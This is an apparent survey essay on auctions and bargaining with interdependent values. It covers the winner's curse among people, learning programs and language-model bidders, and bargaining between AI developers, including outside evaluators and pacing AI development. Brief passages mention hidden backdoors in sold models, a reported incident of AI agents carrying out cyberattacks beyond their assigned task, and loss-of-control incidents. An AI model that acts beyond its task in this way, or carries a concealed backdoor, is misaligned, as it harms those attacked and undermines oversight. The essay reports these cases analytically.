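A ratio of 3.315 holds even for the worst SOS valuations. A seller who knows its bidders' valuation functions might prefer the auction that works best for those functions. Loiseau and colleagues study how hard it is to compute such an auction, without assuming SOS or that higher signals always raise values.

If the auction may use lotteries, a computer can find the best one in time polynomial in the size of the table listing every bidder's value for every combination of signals. Without lotteries, the problem is NP-hard with as few as four bidders, so no fast method is likely to exist. It remains NP-hard even if an efficient auction exists and the seller would accept an auction within any fixed ratio of the best one.

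The size of the table is another obstacle, since ten bidders with ten possible signals each produce ten billion rows. Loiseau and colleagues prove that, in general, even computing the result for a single set of reports can require a number of lookups proportional to the number of rows. The random-sampling auction needs only one calculated value per candidate, which is a large part of its appeal.

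They also consider contracts for which bidders have costs instead of values. Lotteries are much less useful here because one high cost can dominate the average. Suppose one contractor can renovate a house for 1 and another can rebuild it for 10. A coin toss between them gives an average cost of 5.5, and if rebuilding cost 1,000, the average would be about 500 times the lowest cost. With values, a coin toss between two bidders secures at least half of the higher value on average.

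### Guarantees in bilateral trade

A buyer and a seller who cannot rely on outside money face an additional constraint, and the share they can secure depends on whether one measures total value or gains from trade. In the oil-field example with g = ½, the field is worth 0.75 million to the seller on average, and efficient trade would add 0.083 million. Never trading therefore achieves 90% of the best total value but none of the gains from trade.

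In *Interdependent Bilateral Trade*, Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues (2025) study the total value and prove that if both valuations are weighted sums of the two signals, as in the oil-field example, some fixed price always guarantees a constant share of the maximum. For other valuations, the answer depends on how much each side's own signal contributes to its own value. If it contributes nothing for either side, a ratio of 2 is easy to achieve. The seller keeps the object if the seller's average value is higher than the buyer's. Otherwise they trade at a price halfway between the two averages, which both accept whatever their signals are.

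Approximate efficiency is hard to achieve when the seller's own signal determines only part of its value and the buyer knows its own value completely. For some such valuations, no mechanism guarantees any constant share of the optimal welfare. When the buyer accepts a price, the seller learns good news about the object and wants to keep it.

Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, use the more demanding measure, the gains from trade, and study ordinary bargaining in which one side proposes a price. In one of their examples, an object's quality is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. Each side's value is the quality multiplied by a private number between 0 and 1. Sellers of low-quality objects want to pass them off as good by charging a high price, so sellers of good objects must charge even more to be believed, and they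 lose some sales. One equilibrium achieves two-thirds of the possible gains, and the worst achieves an eighth.

The gains can also almost vanish. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the private numbers lie between ½ and 1, and the seller learns only whether the quality is below 0.1. In one equilibrium, buyers assume that any object on offer is bad, so sellers with good news do not sell. Trade then happens at most 10% of the time, only for objects of very low quality, and achieves less than 1% of the possible gains.

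Durvasula and Roughgarden show that, under broad conditions, the equilibrium gains from trade are a constant share of the best possible gains unless the most pessimistic seller signals or the most optimistic buyer signals are rare. When the buyer has no information about quality, a seller with the worst signal can always charge the price it would charge if the buyer knew that signal. A buyer who doesn't know the signal can only be more optimistic, so the buyer accepts this price at least as often. The seller's equilibrium profit is therefore at least what it would earn if the buyer knew the signal, and that profit is part of the gains from trade.

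## The winner's curse among people, learning algorithms and language models

Most of the mechanisms described so far work only if bidders draw the right conclusions from what others do. In a second-price auction with interdependent values, for instance, a firm has to bid what the object would be worth if its rival's signal were just high enough for a tie. Many bidders ignore that winning is bad news about the object's value, and the loss they suffer as a result is called the winner's curse.

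### Buying a company

The curse can arise even without an auction. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes a problem that Samuelson and Bazerman gave to students in 1985. A company's shares are worth between $0 and $100 each to its present owner, depending on the result of an oil exploration project, and every value in that range is equally likely. The shares are always worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner will know the result when it receives the buyer's offer and will accept any offer at least as high as its own value. The problem has the same structure as Akerlof's used-car market, with values on a different scale.

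A typical student reasons that the company is worth $50 to the owner on average and therefore $75 to the buyer, so an offer between the two should make money. But, as with the used cars, owners accept only if the company is worth less to them than the offer, so an offer of b buys companies worth 0.75b to the buyer on average. If the buyer offers $60, the companies it gets are worth $45 to it on average, and it loses $15. Every positive offer loses money on average, so the best offer is zero.

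Of the 123 students who answered without a financial incentive and the 66 who played for money, more than 90% made a positive offer, and most offered between $50 and $75. The offers were only somewhat lower when money was at stake.

Practice did not help much either. In 1987, Weiner, Bazerman and Carroll had 69 MBA students solve the problem 20 times and told them after each trial what the company was worth and how much they had made or lost. Five learned to offer a dollar or less. The others showed no sign of learning, and the average offer rose slightly over the last few trials.

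Part of the difficulty may be that a buyer learns little from a single result. An offer of $60 makes a profit 20% of the time, loses money 40% of the time and is rejected the other 40%. A buyer who always offered $60 would need about 23 trials before its average loss was twice the standard error.

### Auctions for an object with a common value

The petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell first described the winner's curse in 1971 to explain why oil companies had earned so little on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. When several companies estimate the value of the same tract, the one with the highest estimate tends to win the auction, and that estimate is usually too high.

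*I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize* reports the first laboratory test, in which Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and paper clips to MBA students. Each jar was worth $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. The curse was worse when there were more bidders and when they were less certain of the value. However, the students received no feedback between auctions, and a few very high bids raised the average substantially.

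Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, survey experiments that addressed both problems. The experimenters drew the object's value at random from a known range. They gave each bidder a signal that was equally likely to be anywhere within a known distance ε of the value. The highest bidder won and paid their bid. After every auction, bidders saw the true value and everyone's signals and bids.

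The size of the necessary correction follows from the way the signals spread out. On average, n signals divide an interval of length 2ε into n + 1 equal gaps, so the highest signal lies 2ε/(n + 1) below the top of the interval. It therefore exceeds the true value by

ε − 2ε/(n + 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

If ε is $12, the highest signal is too high by $7.20 on average with four bidders and by $9 with seven. A bidder must subtract this much to break even. In equilibrium, bidders subtract almost the whole $12, which leaves the winner an average profit of about $4.80 with four bidders and $3 with seven.

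Inexperienced bidders subtracted far too little from their signals. In the first nine auctions they lost $2.57 on average, when equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. The winner made a profit in only 17% of these auctions, and 40% of the subjects went bankrupt. Bad luck cannot explain the losses, since 82% of the highest bids were above the break-even level. Subjects could have avoided every loss by bidding their signal minus ε, which the experimenters had calculated for them.

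Bidders who had already taken part in at least one such experiment earned an average of $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four, compared with $7.48 in equilibrium. In groups of six or seven, they lost an average of $0.54, compared with an equilibrium profit of $4.82. According to Thaler, they did worse in larger groups because they bid more aggressively, although they should have bid more cautiously.

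Professional experience does not necessarily carry over to the laboratory. Dyer, Kagel and Levin had managers of construction firms bid in auctions for contracts, which go to the lowest bidder, and the managers did no better than students. The researchers thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that worked in their own business but did not apply to an unfamiliar setting. Charness and Levin cite an earlier version of Harrison and List's *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments* (2007) as finding that experienced agents largely avoided the curse in a familiar role but often suffered it in an unfamiliar one.

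The evidence from real oil auctions is harder to interpret. Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen calculated that companies lost an average of $192,128 on each of 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, using a discount rate of 12.5%. With different assumptions, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that the leases had been profitable on average. But they also found that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more if they had reduced all their bids by a constant factor. The winner's curse may explain this overbidding. For the losses on tracts with many bidders, however, Hendricks and his co-authors preferred the explanation that firms allowed for the curse correctly but did not expect so many rivals.

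### Where the mistake comes from

One explanation, Eyster and Rabin's theory of cursed equilibrium (2005), is that bidders correctly predict how often others will take each action but overlook how those actions depend on what the others know. A fully cursed buyer of the company realizes that the seller accepts an offer of b with probability b/100, but believes the company is worth 75 on average at any accepted offer. The buyer therefore offers 37.5, which maximizes its perceived expected profit of b(75 − b)/100.

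Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, tested this explanation by removing the other people. Subjects saw 100 cards on a screen, with values from 0 to 99, which a computer then turned over and shuffled. Each subject named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the subject paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Although there was no seller to misjudge, the average bid ranged from 29 to 39 across versions of the experiment. The best bid was zero, which subjects chose between 8% and 40% of the time, depending on the version.

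Boredom could explain why people avoid a bid of zero, so Charness and Levin also raised every card's value by 20. The best bid was then 40, which earned an average profit of 5 per purchase. Bids averaged 63 or 68, depending on how detailed the instructions were, and more than 80% of all bids were too high.

In another version, half of the cards were worth 0 and the other half 99. The only sensible bids are 0, which is safe, and 99, which loses 99 or gains 49.5 with equal probability. Most subjects saw that any bid in between was pointless, but they still chose 0 only 30% to 59% of the time. Even a fully cursed buyer would bid 0. When Charness and Levin presented the same choices to other people as lotteries, with the possible gains and losses written out, 85% chose the safe option. Few of the high bidders can therefore have wanted the gamble for its own sake. They had trouble working out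 what a bid would mean if it succeeded.

Bidders in real auctions also have to predict what the others will do. Koch and Penczynski conclude that models of bidding in common-value auctions need to allow for both mistaken beliefs about others and a failure to account for what winning implies. Bidding also depends on the kind of uncertainty. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares ordinary common-value auctions with auctions in which the unknown is a probability, such as the chance that a painting is a fake. Subjects in the ordinary auctions tended to bid more than the object was worth on average given their signal. When the unknown was a probability, subjects tended to bid less than in equilibrium, so winners were less likely to suffer the curse.

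### What a learning algorithm would settle on

Whether a bidding program that learns from experience avoids the curse depends on what it records. Suppose a program buys a series of companies in Charness and Levin's modified problem, where the owner's value is between 20 and 120 and the best bid is 40.

A program that sees the value of every company, including those it fails to buy, will find that they are worth 105 to it on average. If it treats this average as the value of whatever it buys, it chooses the bid b that maximizes (b − 20)(105 − b)/100, which is 62.5. More data will not change the average, so the program keeps bidding 62.5 and loses about 0.27 per round.

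Now suppose the program learns a company's value only after buying it. At a bid of 62.5, the companies it buys are worth about 62 to it on average, so it lowers its bid to 41. It then buys worse companies, so it lowers its bid again, and eventually settles at 28. The companies it buys at that price are worth 36 to it on average, and 28 would be the best bid if every company were worth 36 to it. Getting feedback only after winning stops the program from overbidding but leaves it bidding too little. The program treats the extra companies it could buy with a slightly higher bid as also worth 36 to it, when they are worth 42. It earns 0.64 per round, while a bid of 40 would earn 1.

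A program can also ignore the companies' values and record only its average profit from each bid it tries. This average already accounts for owners selling only bad companies, and a failed bid earns zero whether or not the program learns the company's value. With enough trials at every bid, the program will find that 40 is best.

The same differences appear in a common-value auction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses a second-price auction that Avery and Kagel tested in 1997. Two bidders each have a signal between 1 and 4, and the object is worth the sum of the signals to both. A naive bidder with signal x bids x + 2.5, adding the rival's average signal to its own. In equilibrium, each bids 2x. If both bidders instead learn only from the objects they win, they bid 1.5x + 0.5, because the rival's signal averages (1 + x)/2 when it is lower than x.

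| What the program records | Bid for a company worth 20 to 120 | Bid in the auction with a signal of 3 | Winner's average profit in the auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value of every object | 62.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| The value of the objects it wins | 28 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Its own profit from each bid | 40 | 6, if it reaches the equilibrium | 1 |

The third program is less certain to succeed in the auction. If both programs bid 2x, neither can gain by changing its bid. But while both are still learning, each has records of a rival that has since changed its behaviour. These calculations cover simple programs, and commercial bidding software may combine several kinds of data.

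In Charness and Levin's experiment, subjects saw the value of every card they picked, whether or not they had bought it. This kind of feedback keeps the first program at 62.5, close to the subjects' average bids of 63 and 68. But the subjects did not learn the way that program does. They lowered their next bid 52% of the time after a loss and 43% of the time after a profit, and raised it 46% of the time after failing to buy. Increases and decreases were about equally common, so the average changed little. In the two-value version, the first program would also have made the safe bid, but many subjects did not.

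### Language models as bidders

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran auctions with five language models in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (earlier titled *Learning from Synthetic Labs*). Each auction had three bidders, all using the same model. They told each bidder to maximize its expected profit and let it bid once. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash are large models that answer without extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini reasons at length before answering, and Llama-3-8B is a small model with public weights.

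The table shows the average distance between the bids and the theoretical benchmark, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. Shah and colleagues reconstructed the figures for human bidders from published experiments.

| Bidders | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
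| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% | 60.0% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% | 54.1% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% | 59.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% | 53.7% | 32.3% |

GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly with private values, where a bidder needs to know only its own value and the rules, but made large errors when the value was common. With a common value, every model deviated more in the first-price auction than in the second-price auction, as people do. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a stronger winner's curse.

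The percentages count bids that are too low as well as bids that are too high, so they do not measure overbidding. The models often err in the opposite direction from people. In second-price auctions with private values, about 92% of people's incorrect bids are too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's are too low. The common-value results are also based on few bids, since four of the five models made only about 30 bids, or ten auctions' worth, in each type of common-value auction.

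The common-value test may also measure a simpler mistake than a failure to learn from winning. The object's value was between 20 and 29, and each signal was within 20 of it. Any signal between 9 and 40 is equally likely at every possible value, so it gives the bidder no information about the value. About 78% of signals fall in that range. A bidder with a signal of 38 should therefore expect the object to be worth 24.5. A bidder that treats 38 as its estimate will overpay because it ignored the known range, before it considers what its rivals know. Kagel and Levin concentrated on signals for which the ends of the range added no information, so their results isolate the winner's curse better.

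In a separate test of sealed-bid auctions, Shah and colleagues showed the models the results of previous rounds and found no meaningful learning. Developers have since superseded all five models, so these errors do not show how well current models would bid. The newest of the five, GPT-5-mini, dates from August 2025. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studies whether simpler auction interfaces help language models bid, but it does not test the winner's curse. It uses private values, so winning reveals nothing about what the object is worth.

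### What this means for efficient mechanisms

In a pure common-value auction, the winner's curse transfers money from the winner to the seller but doesn't affect efficiency, because the object is worth the same to every bidder. The curse can also leave efficiency intact when bidders value the object differently. Suppose the tract is again worth s_1 + ½ s_2 to firm 1 and s_2 + ½ s_1 to firm 2, with independent signals spread evenly between 0 and 1 million dollars. In a second-price auction, a naive firm with signal s adds half of its rival's average signal and bids s + 0.25 million dollars, instead of the correct 1.5s. If both firms are naive, the one with the higher signal still wins, and it is the firm that values the tract more, but the winner's average profit falls from $333,000 to $250,000.

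If only one firm is naive, the tract goes to the wrong firm 8% of the time. These mistakes happen when the two values are close, so the average loss is only about $2,300.

Naive bidding is more harmful when the bidders differ. In another version of Avery and Kagel's auction, one bidder gets an extra 1 from owning the object, so it should always win. It does in an equilibrium where it bids its signal plus 5 and its rival bids its signal plus 1. But if both were naive, it would bid its signal plus 3.5, its rival would bid its signal plus 2.5, and the rival would win 22% of the time.

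An auction's format can make the necessary inferences easier. In the laboratory comparison mentioned earlier, Kirchkamp and Moldovanu's *An experimental analysis of auctions with interdependent valuations* (2004), the English auction was more efficient than the sealed second-price auction. So people can learn enough from watching others to improve the allocation. They may still lose money, as Levin and Reiss (2020) note that researchers have observed the winner's curse in English auctions too.

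Language models have also done better with rising prices, but only in tests where they knew their own values. When Shah and colleagues replaced a sealed-bid second-price auction with an ascending one, GPT-4o's average error fell from 10.7% to 0.8%. They did not run an ascending auction with a common value, so the result does not show whether the models can learn about an item's value when a rival drops out.

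The designer can also do the inference for the bidders. In the direct form of the generalized Vickrey auction, the auctioneer's price already allows for what winning reveals, so a firm does not have to estimate anything, although it must still believe that reporting its signal honestly is best. Charness and Levin's lotteries suggest that people choose well once somebody has worked out the consequences for them.

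McLean and Postlewaite's two-stage mechanism instead publishes the shared information before the auction, so bidders know their own expected values when they bid. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly when it knew its own value, which suggests that a bidder like it would benefit a lot from the separate first stage. But the payments that encourage honest reports in that stage may be as hard to understand as the auction the mechanism replaces.

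In the company-purchase problem, the buyer could agree to pay 1.25 times the owner's value once that value is known. Buyer and seller would each gain a quarter of the value from every sale, so the buyer would not need to work out what the owner's acceptance implied about the value. But as with an earn-out, the buyer would gain by understating the value, so someone else would have to measure it.

Correcting the mistake without changing the contract would reduce efficiency here. Every sale creates value, but a buyer who understands the problem offers nothing, so no company changes hands. A buyer who always offers $60 acquires 60% of the companies and achieves 36% of the possible gains from trade. On average, the owners gain $18 per trial and the buyer loses $9. These gains may not last, however, because buyers who lose enough money will either stop bidding or go bankrupt, as 40% of Kagel and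 Levin's inexperienced subjects did.

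## Bargaining between AI systems and their developers: how often values are interdependent

The remedies in the earlier sections solve different problems, so a negotiator has to know which problem it faces. Four questions sort most bargains between AI developers, or between AI systems acting for them:

1. Would the other side's private information change what I want? If not, values are private and the Groves payment works.
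2. Does that information have several dimensions? If it is a single number, the payments that rely on single crossing may work.
3. Will the parties observe their payoffs while payments are still possible? If so, two-stage payments can restore efficiency.
4. Can somebody verify the information directly? If so, the designer doesn't need to pay anyone for honesty.

The 2001 theorem is a serious obstacle when the answers are yes, yes, no and no, and the parties' signals are close to independent.

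How often that happens is unknown. Jehiel and Moldovanu argue that informational externalities arise naturally when an auction is part of a larger economic context, but they give examples rather than a count. Their survey ends by asking for empirical work on the size of allocative externalities. The answers in the table are therefore inferred from the structure of each bargain.

| Bargain | Does one side's information change what the other wants? | Several dimensions? | Payoffs known in time? | Verifiable? |
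|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time slots on shared computers | No | – | – | – |
| Jobs that run until they finish | Yes | If length and urgency are both private | Yes | Yes, afterwards |
| Buying a model or data | Yes | Usually | Partly | Partly, by testing |
| Rivals of unknown strength | Yes | Usually | Only after a fight | Sometimes, at a cost |
| A project with a shared danger | Yes | Yes | Not after a catastrophe | Partly, by outside evaluators |

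### Time on shared computers

Suppose two labs share a computing cluster that runs one job at a time, from start to finish. Each lab loses $1,000 an hour until its job is done. Lab 1's job takes 10 hours and lab 2's takes 6, but each lab knows only how long its own job takes. The lab that goes second has to wait for the other's job to finish, so its cost depends on a job length that only the other lab knows. Jehiel and Moldovanu cite two models with this feature, a scheduling model by Hain and Mitra and a queueing model by Kittsteiner and Moldovanu.

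The shorter job should go first. Lab 2 then finishes after 6 hours and lab 1 after 16, at a total cost of $22,000, compared with $26,000 in the other order. Under the Groves payment, lab 1 bears its own cost plus lab 2's cost as calculated from the reports, which comes to $22,000 if lab 1 is honest. If lab 1 claims that its job takes one hour, it goes first and finishes after 10 hours, and the scheduler calculates that lab 2 finishes after 7. Lab 1 then bears only $17,000, although lab 2 actually finishes after 16 hours.

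The scheduler can solve this problem with the cluster's logs. If it waits until both jobs are done and charges lab 1 for lab 2's actual cost, the lie costs lab 1 $26,000 instead of $22,000. A lab that can only guess how long its job will take should report its average estimate.

Hain and Mitra (2004), in *Simple sequencing problems with interdependent costs*, proved that if the scheduler must fix payments in advance, efficient scheduling is possible in ex post equilibrium only if the cost function is concave, which means that each further hour of delay costs no more than the one before. To see why, suppose there are two labs. Going first saves lab 1 the difference between the cost of finishing after both jobs and the cost of finishing after its own. If the cost is the square of the number of hours and lab 2's job takes 6, this saving is 64 − 4 = 60 when lab 1's job takes 2 hours and 256 −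 100 = 156 when it takes 10. Lab 1 would therefore pay more to go first when its job is long, which is when it should go last, and the two drillers had the same conflict. The discussion-paper version adds that when n jobs compete and the cost is a polynomial of degree n − 2 or less, an implementable problem also has a first-best solution, in which the payments balance.

Private urgency adds a second dimension. Suppose delay costs lab 1 $3,000 an hour and lab 2 $2,000 an hour, and lab 2's job takes 4 hours. Going first saves lab 1 $12,000, however long its own job takes. But it costs lab 2 $4,000 if lab 1's job takes 2 hours and $20,000 if it takes 10, so lab 1 should go first only in the first case. Because lab 1 saves the same amount in both cases, no payment fixed in advance can make it behave differently, unless the price leaves it indifferent. A charge of $2,000 for each hour lab 1 actually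 uses works, because lab 1 then pays $4,000 or $20,000 to save $12,000.

The cluster's owner can also remove the interdependence by making every job stop at the end of a fixed slot. Lab 2 then knows when its job will start, so the length of lab 1's job no longer matters to it. The drawback is that machines sit idle when jobs end early, and jobs that run over have to be restarted.

### Buying a model or a dataset

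The seller of an AI model knows more than the buyer about what the model can do, so the buyer's value depends on the seller's information. Whether this prevents trade depends on what the seller loses by selling. A developer that sells a copy of its model to a competitor loses customers, and it loses more if the model is better. With the same numbers as in Akerlof's used-car market, no price leads to a sale.

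Suppose the seller owns a dataset and has no competing business. It keeps the data after the sale, so it loses nothing by selling, whatever the quality. If the data are worth between 0 and 1.5 to the buyer, and 0.75 on average, every owner sells at a price of 0.5. The buyer sometimes regrets the purchase, but the allocation is efficient. If the seller instead grants exclusive rights, it gives up its own use of the data, and the problem from the used-car market returns.

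Testing can replace part of the incentive scheme. A buyer can run the model on questions the seller has never seen, without receiving the model, and offer a price based on the score. But tests reveal some aspects of quality better than others. A model might contain a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, which an ordinary test would miss. A seller who knows about the backdoor loses no more customers by selling that copy than by selling a clean one, so the defect affects only the buyer's payoff. As with the driller's oil estimate, no payment fixed at the time of sale can give the seller a reason to disclose the backdoor.

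A warranty could give the seller a reason to disclose a defect, because the seller would pay if the defect appeared later. Jehiel and Moldovanu are sceptical of such arrangements. Their example is a used car whose price depends on what the buyer finds after a year of driving. They object that assessments of quality are noisy and subjective, that the buyer's behaviour affects them, and that outsiders may be unable to verify them. All three objections apply to a model that the buyer has retrained and whose usage records the buyer controls. A model that the seller runs on its own computers and charges for by use avoids the last objection, since the seller sees every request.

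### Rivals who hide their strength

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* starts from the observation that fighting destroys value, so there is normally some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may not reach it is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve and has reasons to misrepresent it. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay later used mechanism design to ask whether any negotiating procedure could keep the peace.

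Suppose two rivals dispute something worth 100, and rival 1 would win a fight with a known probability of 60%. If each knows only its own cost of fighting, values are private. A 60–40 split gives each side what it would win on average by fighting, without the cost, so both prefer the split whatever their costs are.

Avoiding a fight is harder when strength is private. Let two rivals divide a prize worth 100, and let a fight reduce each side's payoff by 5. Rival 1's chance of winning is equally likely to be 80% or 40%, and only rival 1 knows which. A procedure that always avoids a fight must give the strong and weak types the same share, since a weak rival 1 could otherwise make the strong one's claim. The strong type expects 80 − 5 = 75 from fighting, so the share must be at least 75, which leaves rival 2 at most 25. But rival 2 wins 40% of the time on average and so expects 40 − 5 = 35 from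 fighting, which means no procedure can always avoid a fight. If a fight reduced each side's payoff by 10, a split of 70 to 30 would be just enough to satisfy everyone.

Waiting for results doesn't help, because it takes a fight to reveal rival 1's strength. If rival 1 could prove its chances of winning, the two could split the prize accordingly, 80 to 20 or 40 to 60. But giving proof can destroy the strength, because an AI developer that proves it can break into a rival's systems by showing the flaw it would use also shows the rival what to repair.

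Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a way round this in their work on commitment games with conditional information disclosure. Their agents can make binding commitments that depend on one another's commitments, as computer programs could if each could read the other's code. A strong agent can then reveal its strength only to an agent that has committed to settle on the corresponding terms and not to exploit what it learns. They give conditions under which the result is efficient without a mediator. Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, had already applied the explanations of war to AI systems, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, lists information asymmetries and commitment problems as risk factors. These works classify the causes of conflict but don't show how often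 a hidden fact about one AI system changes what another wants.

The commitments are the hard part. Two companies can't read each other's intentions the way programs might read each other's code, and a company that has learned a secret can't prove that it won't use it, so in practice they need a third party.

### A project that is dangerous to both sides

Suppose two developers must decide together whether to go ahead with a large training run. Developer i privately knows its commercial benefit, b_i, and has private evidence of danger, x_i, measured as the expected loss that the evidence implies for each of them. All figures are in billions of dollars. Going ahead is worth

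b_1 − x_1 − x_2 to developer 1
b_2 − x_1 − x_2 to developer 2

Let b_2 and x_2 both be 2, and compare two situations that developer 1 might be in.

| Developer 1's benefit and evidence | Gain to developer 1 | Gain to developer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 and 3 | 2 | −3 | −1 |

They should go ahead in the first situation and stop in the second. But developer 1 gains 2 from going ahead in both, so payments based on reports can't lead it to behave differently in the two. It is like a driller whose large oil estimate offsets a high cost.

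Verifying either the benefits or the evidence is enough to solve the problem. If everyone can see the evidence, only the benefits are private, and the Groves payment works. If everyone can see the benefits, developer 1 can pay developer 2 half the difference between their benefits whenever they go ahead. With benefits of 5 and 2, it pays 1.5, and each developer gains 3.5 − x_1 − x_2, which is half of the total. Both then want to go ahead when it is efficient, so neither has a reason to misreport its evidence. A developer's commercial benefit is mostly a forecast, which an outsider would find hard to audit, while evidence of danger consists largely of records, such as test results and logs of what a model did.

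Developers who train similar models by similar methods probably see related warning signs, so a scoring rule could reward reports that agree. With only a few developers, though, the rewards would have to be large. Companies can't pay more than they own, and Jehiel and Moldovanu note that when payments are limited, the impossibility persists if signals are close enough to independent.

Two-stage payments fail for the worst outcomes, because a catastrophe may leave nobody to measure the loss, collect the money or pay it. The developer would have to pay beforehand. It could post a bond equal to the harm, H, that an accident would do to everyone else, and get it back if the project ended safely. If the developer thinks the probability of an accident is p, it expects to lose pH, the expected harm to others, so it would weigh the danger correctly. But for a 1% chance of $50 trillion in harm, the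 developer would have to post $50 trillion, far more than any company could raise, even though the expected loss is $500 billion. With a smaller bond, it would take only part of the harm into account. Somebody must also decide when a project has ended safely, which is difficult if the model remains in use.

### Outside evaluators and the pace of AI development

The debate over how fast to develop AI involves interdependent values. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, one of his reasons was an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task.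 He proposed that each leading company first give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and finally governments would seek a worldwide agreement. He argued that voluntary standards would work better if embedded evaluators could verify compliance. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

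A company's evidence about its own models matters to everyone, but much of it is unavailable to outsiders. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

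Developers could publish what they know. If the evidence is easy to verify, publication should spread without any payments. Suppose a developer's evidence puts the risk of a serious accident at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5%, all equally likely. If outsiders take silence to mean the average of 3%, developers at 1% and 2% will publish. Silence then implies an average of 4%, so a developer at 3% publishes too, and then one at 4%, until outsiders take silence to mean 5%.

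This process breaks down if developers have other reasons for silence. If half of them can't publish because the evidence would also reveal trade secrets, those at 1, 2 and 3% still publish when they can, but those at 4 and 5% stay silent because outsiders can't tell them apart from the developers who can't publish. Outsiders then take silence to mean about 3.4%. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two such reasons, that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, and explains that evaluators with deep access can publish reasoned conclusions instead.

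Publication can itself increase the danger. The theorem leaves this out because its reports have an effect only through the mechanism. On 5 November, the nonprofit evaluator METR released an analysis, from a project separate from the embedded programme, which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot. He said the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

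The evaluators' contracts therefore have to let outsiders learn something from an evaluator's silence again. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six evaluators may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Readers can then tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result. At the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, evaluators need the company's permission to publish, so outsiders can infer little from their silence.

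OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms are narrower, as METR's arrangement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Substantive talks only with pre-approved staff, unless OpenAI is brought in |
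| Redactions | Only narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining what is missing | METR may do so publicly | Apollo may do so publicly |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which again makes silence informative.

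NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that interviews with employees matter because they show outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that such evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations that lasts only six weeks.

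Courts can still act as a late-payment scheme for some harms, by making a company pay after the harm occurs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Damages or fines would give a company some reason to act on warning signs it has kept to itself, but only if the accident leaves a working court and a company able to pay.

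Even perfect evaluators would establish only how dangerous a project is, not what each company gains from it. Competitors rarely pay one another to stop, and according to The Indian Express, Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, turned to principles for legislation.

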